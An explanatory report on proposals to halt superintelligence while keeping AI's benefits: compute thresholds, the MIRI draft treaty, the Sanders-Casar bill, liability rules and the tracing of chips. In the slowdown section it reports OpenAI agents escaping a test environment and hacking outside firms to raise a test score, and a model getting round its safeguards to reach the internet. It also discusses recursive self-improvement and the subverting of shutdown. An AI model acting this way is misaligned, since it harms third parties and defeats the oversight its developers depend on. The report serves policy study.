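# Can superintelligence be prevented while the benefits of AI are kept, and has anyone modelled how?

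## What is to be prevented, and what is to be kept?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that would exceed the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Several companies are trying to build it. Since 2025, a growing number of scientists, politicians and employees of those companies have called for slowing or stopping this work. Most of them also want to keep the benefits AI already provides or might soon provide, such as medical research and scientific tools. In this debate, a halt is any ban or pause on making AI more capable than a set limit.

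Superintelligence is loosely defined. The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), the best-known call for a prohibition, refers to systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) presented the same statement for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit behind it, but set a lower threshold of "outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". A system that beats everyone at mathematics, programming and persuasion but cannot learn an unfamiliar job over several months might meet the second definition but not the first. Neither wording comes with a test, which a petition can do without but a law would need.

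### Training, inference and the chip-year

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, a program that combines its input with a very long list of numbers, the weights, to produce an output. Training is the computation that sets the weights, and it has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from books, websites and computer code. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In reinforcement learning, the developer sets tasks that can be scored, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that has to pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and an algorithm changes the weights to make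 high-scoring attempts more likely.

Running the finished model is called inference. The model computes its answer token by token, and its weights do not change. Proposals for a halt that keeps the benefits depend on the distinction between training and inference, because a government can in principle forbid new training and still allow inference. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, tells a lay audience that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would all keep working if companies stopped building stronger models tomorrow. That is right about the weights, but training and inference are not fully separate. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, because the model has to produce its attempts before anyone can score them. A finished model also often answers better when its operator lets it compute for longer or connects it to better software,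 so its capability can still improve while its weights are frozen.

Developers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. As a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per weight per token, and inference takes two. Pretraining a model of 10¹¹ weights on 10¹³ tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while generating each token of an answer takes about 2 × 10¹¹. The training run uses as much computation as generating some thirty trillion tokens of answers, and the developer has to complete it before the model can serve any customers.

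To get from operations to hardware one needs the speed of a chip. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In a large training run the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other, and 40% of the maximum is a reasonable working figure. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so one chip-year comes to:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP

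The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban all training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require owners of more than 16 H100 chips to move them into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so they would need five years to reach the training limit. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, an estimated 30 or so models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training by 2025, the first of which was OpenAI's GPT-4. Performing 10²⁵ FLOP takes close to 800 H100s running for a year, or nearly 10,000 running for a month.

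The conversion is accurate to within perhaps a factor of two. Utilisation differs from run to run, and the H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers assumed in the figure of 10¹⁵. Newer chips are faster still, so drafters count H100-equivalents (amounts of hardware as powerful as one H100) instead of chips.

The three inputs to AI progress are computing power, algorithms and data. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that "scaling laws" tie growth in general ability to growth in computing power, and that more than a decade of evidence supports them. But the scaling laws that researchers measured relate computing power to a model's error in predicting text. Useful or dangerous skills change much less predictably as that error falls.

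Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, which is called algorithmic efficiency. Rodriguez gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in early 2025 released a model to rival the best American ones, reportedly built with a fraction of the computing power. This complicates a halt, because if better methods cut the computation needed for some capability to a third, a developer at the legal threshold can build what used to take three times as much. Capability also depends on data. A model learns little about a subject that its training text barely covers, and reinforcement learning needs tasks that a person or a program can score.

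Chips are the only one of these inputs that an inspector can count. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. MIRI built its draft around that bottleneck. New algorithms are harder to track because a person can memorize one and take it elsewhere. AI systems also now do part of the work of finding new algorithms. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, the prospect that most worries people inside the companies, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, possibly faster than their human supervisors can follow.

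### Ban, pause or slowdown

People who want to restrict AI do not all want the same thing, and reports often blur their demands together. In September 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) described a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence permanently. *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (Mint, 2026) reports that he urged Congress in December both to ban superintelligence and to pause the development of advanced AI. The two requests are compatible, because the pause would apply to systems far less capable than those he wants to ban.

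A conditional pause lasts until stated conditions are met. The October 2025 statement calls for one, although it uses the word "prohibition". Its signatories want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the total above 50,000. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, but another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed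 in a 2023 open letter.

Both readings fit the text, because the statement doesn't say who would judge whether its conditions are met, or by what measure. The pause amounts to a ban if the consensus never forms, and to a short moratorium if a government declares next year that it has. The public's view is also less settled than the campaign around the statement suggested. Hardin reports that in FLI's poll, 64% of Americans held that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, FLI's president at the time, restated the second figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because someone can reject an unregulated industry, or have no opinion of it, without taking any position on superintelligence.

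A slowdown differs from both because development continues. Rodriguez describes two kinds, checkpoints and speed limits. With checkpoints, companies build until a model shows a dangerous capability, such as advanced hacking, and may continue only after proving they can control it. If a company can't prove this, the checkpoint works like a conditional pause. With a speed limit, governments cap the computing power for any single training run and raise the cap slowly.

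Calls for a slowdown multiplied in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September an internal OpenAI model got round its safeguards and reached the internet, after which the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

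One week after the July disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprinted it with 1,224 signatures, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one, with a third party to back it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

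It is debatable how well the signatures reflect opinion inside the companies. By one rough count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior figures were much better represented, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording far too soft. He said experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

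By September Amodei had gone from wanting the option to wanting developers to use it. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI took a slightly different position on the day the second essay appeared, proposing "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*. Such a limit assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, and restricts only how smart it becomes.

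*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) uses an analogy to distinguish a slowdown from a stop. A car is doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei proposes slowing to 50, but the driver needs to stop. (The mathematician Olle Häggström revised the 50 to 85 after reading the second essay.) The analogy is fair if the fog stays equally thick at every speed, which Amodei denies. He argues, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that "an extra year or two" of work on today's models could greatly reduce the danger. The two men therefore disagree about whether safety research can catch up while capabilities still advance. If it can, a slowdown may be enough. Otherwise, a slowdown does little more than delay the accident, and only a ban or a conditional pause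 would prevent it.

### Three questions in one

Whether superintelligence can be prevented while the benefits of AI are kept involves three questions. One is the technical question of whether anybody could define a limit, find the chips, monitor the research and notice a hidden project in time. Much of this depends on verification, which means checks that let one party confirm that another is keeping an agreement without having to trust it.

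People also disagree about which AI systems the benefits will come from. Rodriguez believes that today's models alone could transform science and medicine, and that users have barely begun to exploit them. MIRI's draft would still allow narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation. Amodei hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he expects this to come from general models much stronger than today's. A halt would sacrifice little if most of the value lies in models that already exist. If it lies in the next few generations, people will die whom those models could have saved, and defenders of a halt have to show that the risk it averts outweighs that loss.

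The remaining question is whether governments would act to prevent superintelligence, and keep doing so. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) records that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in September 2026, and that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same week.

A plan can look sound on any one of these three questions and still fail as a whole, because a better answer to one can worsen the answer to another. A lower compute threshold leaves a wider margin of safety, but it forbids more useful work and gives governments more reason to refuse. Intrusive inspections make cheating harder but make governments less likely to sign.

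### What counts as having modelled a halt

People claim to have "modelled" or "worked out" a halt in at least five senses, and the claims deserve different amounts of trust.

A drafted design specifies who must do what. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, has fifteen articles, thresholds in FLOP and H100-equivalents, an inspectorate and a withdrawal procedure. Critics can search it for loopholes and contradictions, which is very useful because nobody can find these in a vague proposal. But a design contains no forecast of what will happen if it is adopted. The text of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, from which MIRI's team borrowed, gives no indication of how many more states would build the bomb.

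A numerical estimate derives a quantity, such as the number of years a hidden project would need to complete a given training run, from stated assumptions. The chip-year estimate above is a very small example. A reader who doubts an input can change it and recalculate the result, which in this field often changes by a factor of ten.

A scenario describes one connected course of events, with dates and actors. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, is an example. Writing events in order exposes gaps that a list of policies hides, such as who pays for the inspectors and what happens between signature and the first inspection. But each added detail makes the scenario less likely, even though it also makes it more vivid.

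Formal models use equations or game theory to derive a conclusion from premises. For example, if each year of delay gives safety researchers more time but also raises the chance that a less careful developer builds superintelligence first, a formal model can give the length of pause at which the gain and the loss cancel out. The derivation is certain, unlike anything else here, but the premises are usually much simpler than the world, and changing one can reverse the answer.

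In role-played exercises, people, often former officials, play governments and companies and react to one another over several rounds. Players make moves that no author would have thought of, such as stalling an inspection over a point of protocol. Two groups given the same briefing may reach different outcomes, so one session is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it would.

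## Where would the line be drawn between permitted and forbidden AI?

No superintelligence exists yet to serve as an example, so drafters of a ban have to forbid something that comes earlier and that an official can recognise. They have drawn lines by the amount of computation used to train a model, by what the model can do, by how its developer designs it, and by the steps a developer must take before using one model to help build the next.

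Three existing kinds of AI make good test cases for where to draw the line. A protein-structure model, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, only predicts the shape a chain of amino acids folds into. A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, answers questions on almost any subject. An AI-research agent is a general model connected to software that lets it write code, run experiments on other models and choose the next experiment based on the results. People who want a halt without losing the benefits of AI would like a rule that permits the protein model, leaves the assistant on sale and stops the research agent.

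### Lines drawn by training compute

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty built around a global cap on training compute. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), covers the same idea at much greater length and sets two thresholds. States would ban every new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (the "Strict Threshold"). Runs between 10²² FLOP (the "Monitored Threshold") and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and officials would monitor them. Anyone could train freely below 10²² FLOP.

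The United States and China would lead the coalition that runs the agreement as the initial members of its Executive Council, which could admit other states later. A technical body would coordinate the limits and the checks. Members would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor every cluster above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025). They would also forbid research that advances toward superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify. Countries that stayed outside would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their projects if necessary. Scher and colleagues want every country covered because they think that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

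Scher and colleagues chose the low figure of 10²⁴ as a precaution, not as an estimate of where superintelligence begins. They admit that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and setting the limit too high could do enormous harm. They also want to stop well short of superintelligence, before anyone builds a general system that can automate AI research, because such a system might produce something far beyond human ability within months or a few years.

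With the chip-year worked out earlier (about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP), the main thresholds convert to hardware as follows:

| Threshold | What would happen above it | H100s running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring under MIRI's draft | 0.8 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban under MIRI's draft | 80 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Pause under the Sanders-Casar bill | 800 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban under Anthony Aguirre's proposal | 80,000 |

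Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that could stay outside a monitored facility, would reach the lowest threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. Their owner would need approval to continue past that point, but no inspector would visit, so the coalition would depend on the owner to ask for it.

Under MIRI's draft, a developer could train another GPT-3 with approval, but not another DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that makes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download, at about 5 × 10²⁴, or roughly four and five times the limit. GPT-4 and the other models above 10²⁵ are far over it. People could keep using all of these models, because the ban applies only to new training.

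The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, sets a higher threshold. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the bill would pause work on systems that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train until a federal review process is running. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that rivalled the best American models of its day, would be well under that threshold. An American company could therefore train a model of R1's size during the pause, and methods developed since then would make it stronger than R1.

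Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, would limit how AI systems are run as well as how they are trained. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes capping the total computation that goes into any output of a model at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the rate at which a system may run at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The rate cap is generous, since it equals the theoretical maximum of 100,000 H100 chips and would let a model with 10¹¹ weights generate half a billion tokens per second. A system running at that rate would reach the 10²⁷ FLOP cap in about four months.

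The MIRI team and Aguirre both want to prevent superintelligence, but their compute limits differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because the rest of their plans differ. MIRI's limit has to allow for uncertainty about how capability grows, whereas Aguirre intends his only as a barrier against a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, probably would not stop a general system powerful enough to disrupt society, so he adds liability and licensing rules to address that risk. The size of the gap also reflects how little evidence there is for any particular number.

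### Lines drawn by capability

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence by what it can do in the permanent part of their ban, but their one-page summary and their press release word the definition differently. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers a system that shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The press release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government.

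Today's assistants write code, translate and pass professional exams about as well as trained people do, so under the summary's wording a prosecutor could argue that they already match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The press release's wording makes that argument harder, but it leaves open which humans count. This matters because a current assistant beats the average adult in many more subjects than it beats leading specialists. The wording also leaves open how to count domains, so a court that divided mental work into a few broad fields could reach a different verdict from one that used a list of several hundred occupations.

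Katalina, a lawyer who moved into AI safety research, made a more basic objection to some proposed bans in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025). A law that forbids whatever AI could lead to human extinction "cannot trigger until after the damage is done", when nobody is left to enforce it. Other laws apply before any harm occurs. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has broken in, and American export law punishes the unlicensed supply of restricted software whatever the supplier intended. Nuclear agreements use thresholds such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. Katalina wants similar thresholds for abilities that would make a catastrophe possible, such as autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception.

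One reply is that the law often uses vague definitions. Courts distinguish murder from manslaughter by what the killer intended, which nobody can observe. Katalina answers that society survives a wrong verdict in a murder trial. Companies also have more reason to test the limits of a rule when the penalty is only a fine, as multinationals do when they arrange their taxes to stay just within the law.

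The Sanders-Casar bill's definition concerns a capability to disempower people, so in principle an official could act before anyone came to harm. But it would be hard to establish that a system has that capability, since nobody can safely test whether it could overthrow a government. Evaluators would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as copying itself to another server or keeping up a lie over a long conversation.

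Casar said the bill would also immediately halt other dangerous capabilities, including the ability to develop biochemical weapons and the ability "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. As well as fines, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies could lose their authorisation to operate, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

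The nuclear comparison also supports limiting an input, an approach that Katalina, a lawyer, distrusts. An inspector can weigh eight kilograms of plutonium. The nearest equivalent in AI is a number of FLOP, but Katalina calls compute caps a blunt proxy that company lawyers would soon find ways around. They probably would, though companies can get around capability tests too. A developer can test half-heartedly, and a model that fails a test may pass it three months later because somebody has found a better way to prompt it.

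Capability tests also come late, because evaluators need a trained model to test. Aguirre warns in a footnote that building a system and only then deciding whether it is deeply unsafe is "a dangerous road", because the developer will have spent so much that it will be under great pressure to use the system, and somebody may steal it. A capability limit therefore works better with a compute limit that applies first, so that developers need permission before they train the model to be tested. The Sanders-Casar bill has this structure, although its compute limit lasts only until the new department has written its rules.

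The Senate version is S. 5493 and the House version is H.R. 10538. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the proposal was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In November, after the Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, Landes reported that both bills were still in committee. All unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the Act unless the outgoing Congress passes it in December.

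### Lines drawn by design

Aguirre's rule for systems short of superintelligence depends on how three properties combine. Autonomy is the ability to act without step-by-step direction, generality is breadth, and intelligence means being very good at the tasks in question. Aguirre argues that the most acute dangers come from systems that are high in all three. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general. A modest personal assistant may be general and autonomous but not very intelligent, and a system that only answers questions can be general and intelligent but is not autonomous.

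He would hold developers and operators of the triple combination strictly liable instead of banning it outright, so they would pay for harm even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full damages from any one of the companies involved. In some cases executives would personally face criminal charges, and a judge could halt a dangerous training run. A developer could avoid all this with a "safety case", a documented argument that the system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably under control. Licensing would follow, and developers of the most capable systems would have to give quantitative safety guarantees before starting to build.

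This approach is attractive because the company has to show that its system isn't dangerous, so regulators don't have to show that it is superintelligent. Aguirre expects most companies to respond by not building fully general autonomous systems until they can make them trustworthy.

Liability is a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, though. No company can pay for damage larger than its value, and a founder who expects to build the most valuable product in history may accept that risk. Aguirre considers liability the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks and wants it mainly because legislators could clarify it quickly, before a regulator exists. Autonomy is the easiest of his three properties to add, because a customer can put a passive model in a short program that feeds each answer back as the next instruction. Joint liability would at least give the developer a reason to care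 what customers do with the model.

### Lines drawn by process

Amodei, who considers an outright pause infeasible, proposed in November 2026 that developers be required to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a new model help build its successor. The rule would restrict this one use of the model but not its size or abilities. The wait could give people time to look for sabotage or hidden aims.

The effect of this waiting period depends on how fast AI is developing. If the wait starts when a model is finished, and each model helps build the next, there could be at most about six generations a year with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. If a new generation takes six months anyway, the rule would slow a developer very little, especially since engineers could keep using the previous model during the wait. If AI systems became able to produce a successor in a week, the wait would cut the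 number of generations from about fifty a year to a handful. It would therefore matter most during fast recursive self-improvement. But it wouldn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, and four very large improvements could be enough to reach superintelligence.

A regulator would also have to decide what counts as using AI to help develop AI. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some major technology companies already said AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. An engineer who asks a new model to find a bug in the training software is, strictly speaking, using it to build its successor. If the rule covered that, it would change the daily work of nearly everyone at an AI company. If it covered only models that run research projects from start to finish, a company could avoid it by keeping a person nominally in charge of each project.

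### The same three systems under each rule

| Rule | Protein-structure model | Chat assistant on sale | AI-research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ban and research limits of Scher and colleagues | Free or monitored if small; the largest exceed the limit | Stays in use, without a larger successor | The model stays legal, but much of its work does not |
| Pause and capability ban of Sanders and Casar | Permitted, unless it can help develop biological weapons | Probably stays; stronger versions need federal approval | Halted if it develops AI in place of humans |
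| Caps and liability of Aguirre | Permitted as narrow and passive | Permitted, with lighter liability if passive | Strict liability, later a licence |
| Amodei's waiting period | Unaffected | Unaffected | Permitted after 60 to 90 days |

Among protein models, AlphaFold 2 is an easy case. DeepMind trained it on 128 cores of Google's AI chips for about eleven days, which comes to roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, below even MIRI's monitored range. ESM3, a 2024 model that designs new proteins as well as predicting their structure, is harder to place. EvolutionaryScale reported about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for it, just over MIRI's limit, although it can't plan, persuade or write software. A rule that counts only operations would treat it like a chat model trained with the same number of operations. The coalition would have to exempt such models, and somebody would then have to check that a training run declared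 as biology contained nothing else. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the difficulty would be the clause on biochemical weapons, since a tool that designs useful proteins may also be able to design harmful ones.

None of the four rules would take today's chat assistants away from their users. Tom's Guide reads the Sanders-Casar bill as not automatically prohibiting existing chatbots, and Scher and colleagues intend people to keep current AI. But developers retrain these assistants every few months to add recent knowledge, fix errors and block newly discovered misuse. Under a pause on developing models above 10²⁵ FLOP, a regulator would have to decide whether each update was maintenance or forbidden development. A strict interpretation could leave known safety faults unrepaired, while a lenient one would give companies a strong incentive to describe new capabilities as maintenance.

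The research agent is the hardest case because it is often the same model as the assistant. A developer can turn a model already on sale into an agent within hours by connecting it to a code editor and a supply of chips. A training threshold can't separate the two when they share a training run. MIRI's draft deals with the agent through its limits on research. To enforce those limits, the coalition would have to find out what the model was working on, because an inspector who looked only at the chips would see permitted inference on an approved model.

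Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar said the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", which it explains as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. That definition would leave out a company where ten people supervise work that used to need a thousand, because the work still has human input. Under Aguirre's design rule, an agent that is excellent at machine-learning research but poor at everything else could qualify for the safe harbour for narrow systems, even though it could start runaway self-improvement. Aguirre addresses this in a footnote, saying it would be wise to forbid AI that can improve itself autonomously. Without that addition, his rule would be much weaker against recursive self-improvement than against a general-purpose agent.

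### More capability from the same training run

Developers can raise a model's capability in several ways that add little or nothing to the number of FLOP in its original training run.

Post-training is the work done on a model after pretraining, much of it reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made R1 by post-training its existing model, V3. Pretraining V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (37 billion active weights × 14.8 trillion tokens × 6 operations per weight per token), which is most of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues give for R1. Post-training made the model far better at mathematics and programming with modest additional computation.

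The legal question is whether to count each training run separately or to add up all the computation spent on a model's weights. Suppose a developer takes a model that cost 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gives it another 10²³ of reinforcement learning. Counted alone, the new run is a tenth of MIRI's Strict Threshold and needs only approval. Counted with the earlier training, the total is about five times the threshold, and the run is forbidden. Scher and colleagues measure total training FLOP. If officials applied that to everything ever spent on a set of weights, further training of nearly every leading chat model would be forbidden, even to fix faults. If they counted each run separately, developers could keep improving existing models, which are also the strongest ones.

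Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on answers written by a stronger one, the teacher. The student gains much of the teacher's skill without repeating the teacher's training. DeepSeek did this with R1 in 2025, using several smaller open models as students. Training an existing student of 30 billion weights on five billion tokens of a teacher's answers takes about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the level at which MIRI's monitoring would begin. Sixteen H100s could finish it in under two days. Distillation doesn't normally make a student better than its teacher, so the danger is less that it will produce superintelligence than that it will spread existing abilities to people nobody monitors.

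With longer inference, an operator can let a model reason for an hour instead of a minute, or have it produce a thousand solutions and keep the one that passes a test. The operator can also run many copies at once. Assuming 40% utilisation, which is optimistic for inference, sixteen H100s could generate about 32,000 tokens per second from a model with 10¹¹ weights, enough for several hundred copies working in parallel. Under MIRI's draft, that cluster would not have to be in a monitored building.

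Scher and colleagues rely mostly on a margin of safety here. If the largest new model is small enough, it may remain harmless even after someone has added clever post-training and a lot of inference compute. The coalition could also change the thresholds later, and its limits on research are meant to stop people finding better methods. This is a reasonable answer for models trained after the agreement begins, but it does less about existing models that already exceed the limit. Those models have no such margin, and anyone who has downloaded the weights of R1 or gpt-oss-120B can keep working on them in private.

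Aguirre's caps apply directly to longer inference, because they count the compute used to run a model as well as to train it, and they also limit the rate of computation. On a broad reading, "the total compute going into any AI model output" would also include the teacher model's training when a student model produces the output. That would close the distillation loophole in principle, but an official would need to know where the student's training data came from. The caps are also too high to stop any of the examples above, which all fit comfortably within 10²⁷ FLOP, so in practice his liability rules would have to restrain them.

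Sanders and Casar's summary addresses post-training directly by including systems that "can easily be modified" to reach human level. That would let a regulator judge a model by what a competent engineer could turn it into within a few weeks, which is a better guide to the danger than its score on the day of release. Their press release leaves the phrase out of its definition, but it does give the new department the job of monitoring frontier systems throughout their life. Tom's Guide adds that the department could order a dangerous system to be taken off the internet, modified or shut down. Those powers work against a model on a company's servers but are much less useful against a distilled copy on someone's own machine.

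Amodei's waiting period would need a rule for updates. If every round of post-training produced a "new model" with a fresh wait of 60 to 90 days, a company that improved its model monthly could never use the latest version for research. If an update instead inherited the old model's clearance, the company could make all its improvements through updates and never wait again. To work, the rule would need some measure of how much a model had changed. The obvious candidates are the computation used for the update and the model's results on capability tests.

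## Could the world's AI chips be found and their use checked?

A limit on training compute works only if officials know where the chips are and what their owners run on them. Under MIRI's draft, the coalition would find the existing chips, move them into declared data centres, and check that those centres run existing models and train no new ones above the limit. Governments have experience finding and guarding dangerous hardware, mainly uranium and missiles, but they have never had to prove to a rival what a computer is calculating.

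### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few factories can make them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, are each the size of a school bus and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Only the German firm Zeiss supplies their mirrors.

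*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two of MIRI's leaders, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would need over a decade to replicate this supply chain. That is an advocate's estimate, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC already makes AI chips for Huawei on older ASML machines, though the chips are weaker than Nvidia's best. Inspectors would therefore need access to factories in China as well as Taiwan.

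In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) sketch a halt that relies only on stopping chip production. A few dozen advanced factories would stop making AI chips, and rival states could confirm this from satellite images and electricity use, without inspecting data centres. But the chips already sold would keep running, and Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts from 2025 that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Each year of delay would therefore leave much more computing power outside the halt.

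Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth finding even though this growth means new ones will soon outnumber them, because the absolute number of missing chips matters, whatever their share of the total. If the world had ten million H100-equivalents and officials found 99% of them, 100,000 would still be missing, enough for a serious hidden project.

A search for chips could start with paper records. Nvidia and the companies that build servers know their direct customers, importers file customs declarations, and firms list their chips as assets when they claim tax deductions for depreciation. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2025, so a cluster of 10,000 appears in its buyer's accounts as a purchase of about $300 million. Barnett and colleagues give shipment tracking their top grade for readiness, meaning that it faces no technological hurdle.

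The records get worse after the first sale. Owners resell chips or rent them out through intermediaries, and some buyers smuggle them, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board names as a risk. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how little records reveal when both buyer and seller want to hide a deal. Under a treaty, the Chinese authorities would also be looking for these chips, which should make private smuggling harder. But if a government itself is hiding chips, its tax and customs records are very weak evidence.

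Electricity use is harder to falsify. *If Anyone Builds It* compares one AI chip's power use to an average American home's, so a site with several hundred thousand chips needs as much power as a small city, along with transmission lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. A site inside a mountain would still need power. The Cheyenne Mountain Complex, an American military bunker in Colorado, has diesel generators that could probably run about 10,000 top chips, burning roughly one tanker of fuel a day. That fuel estimate seems low, because cooling and the rest of the server roughly double a chip's power draw, and two tankers a day would be easier to notice.

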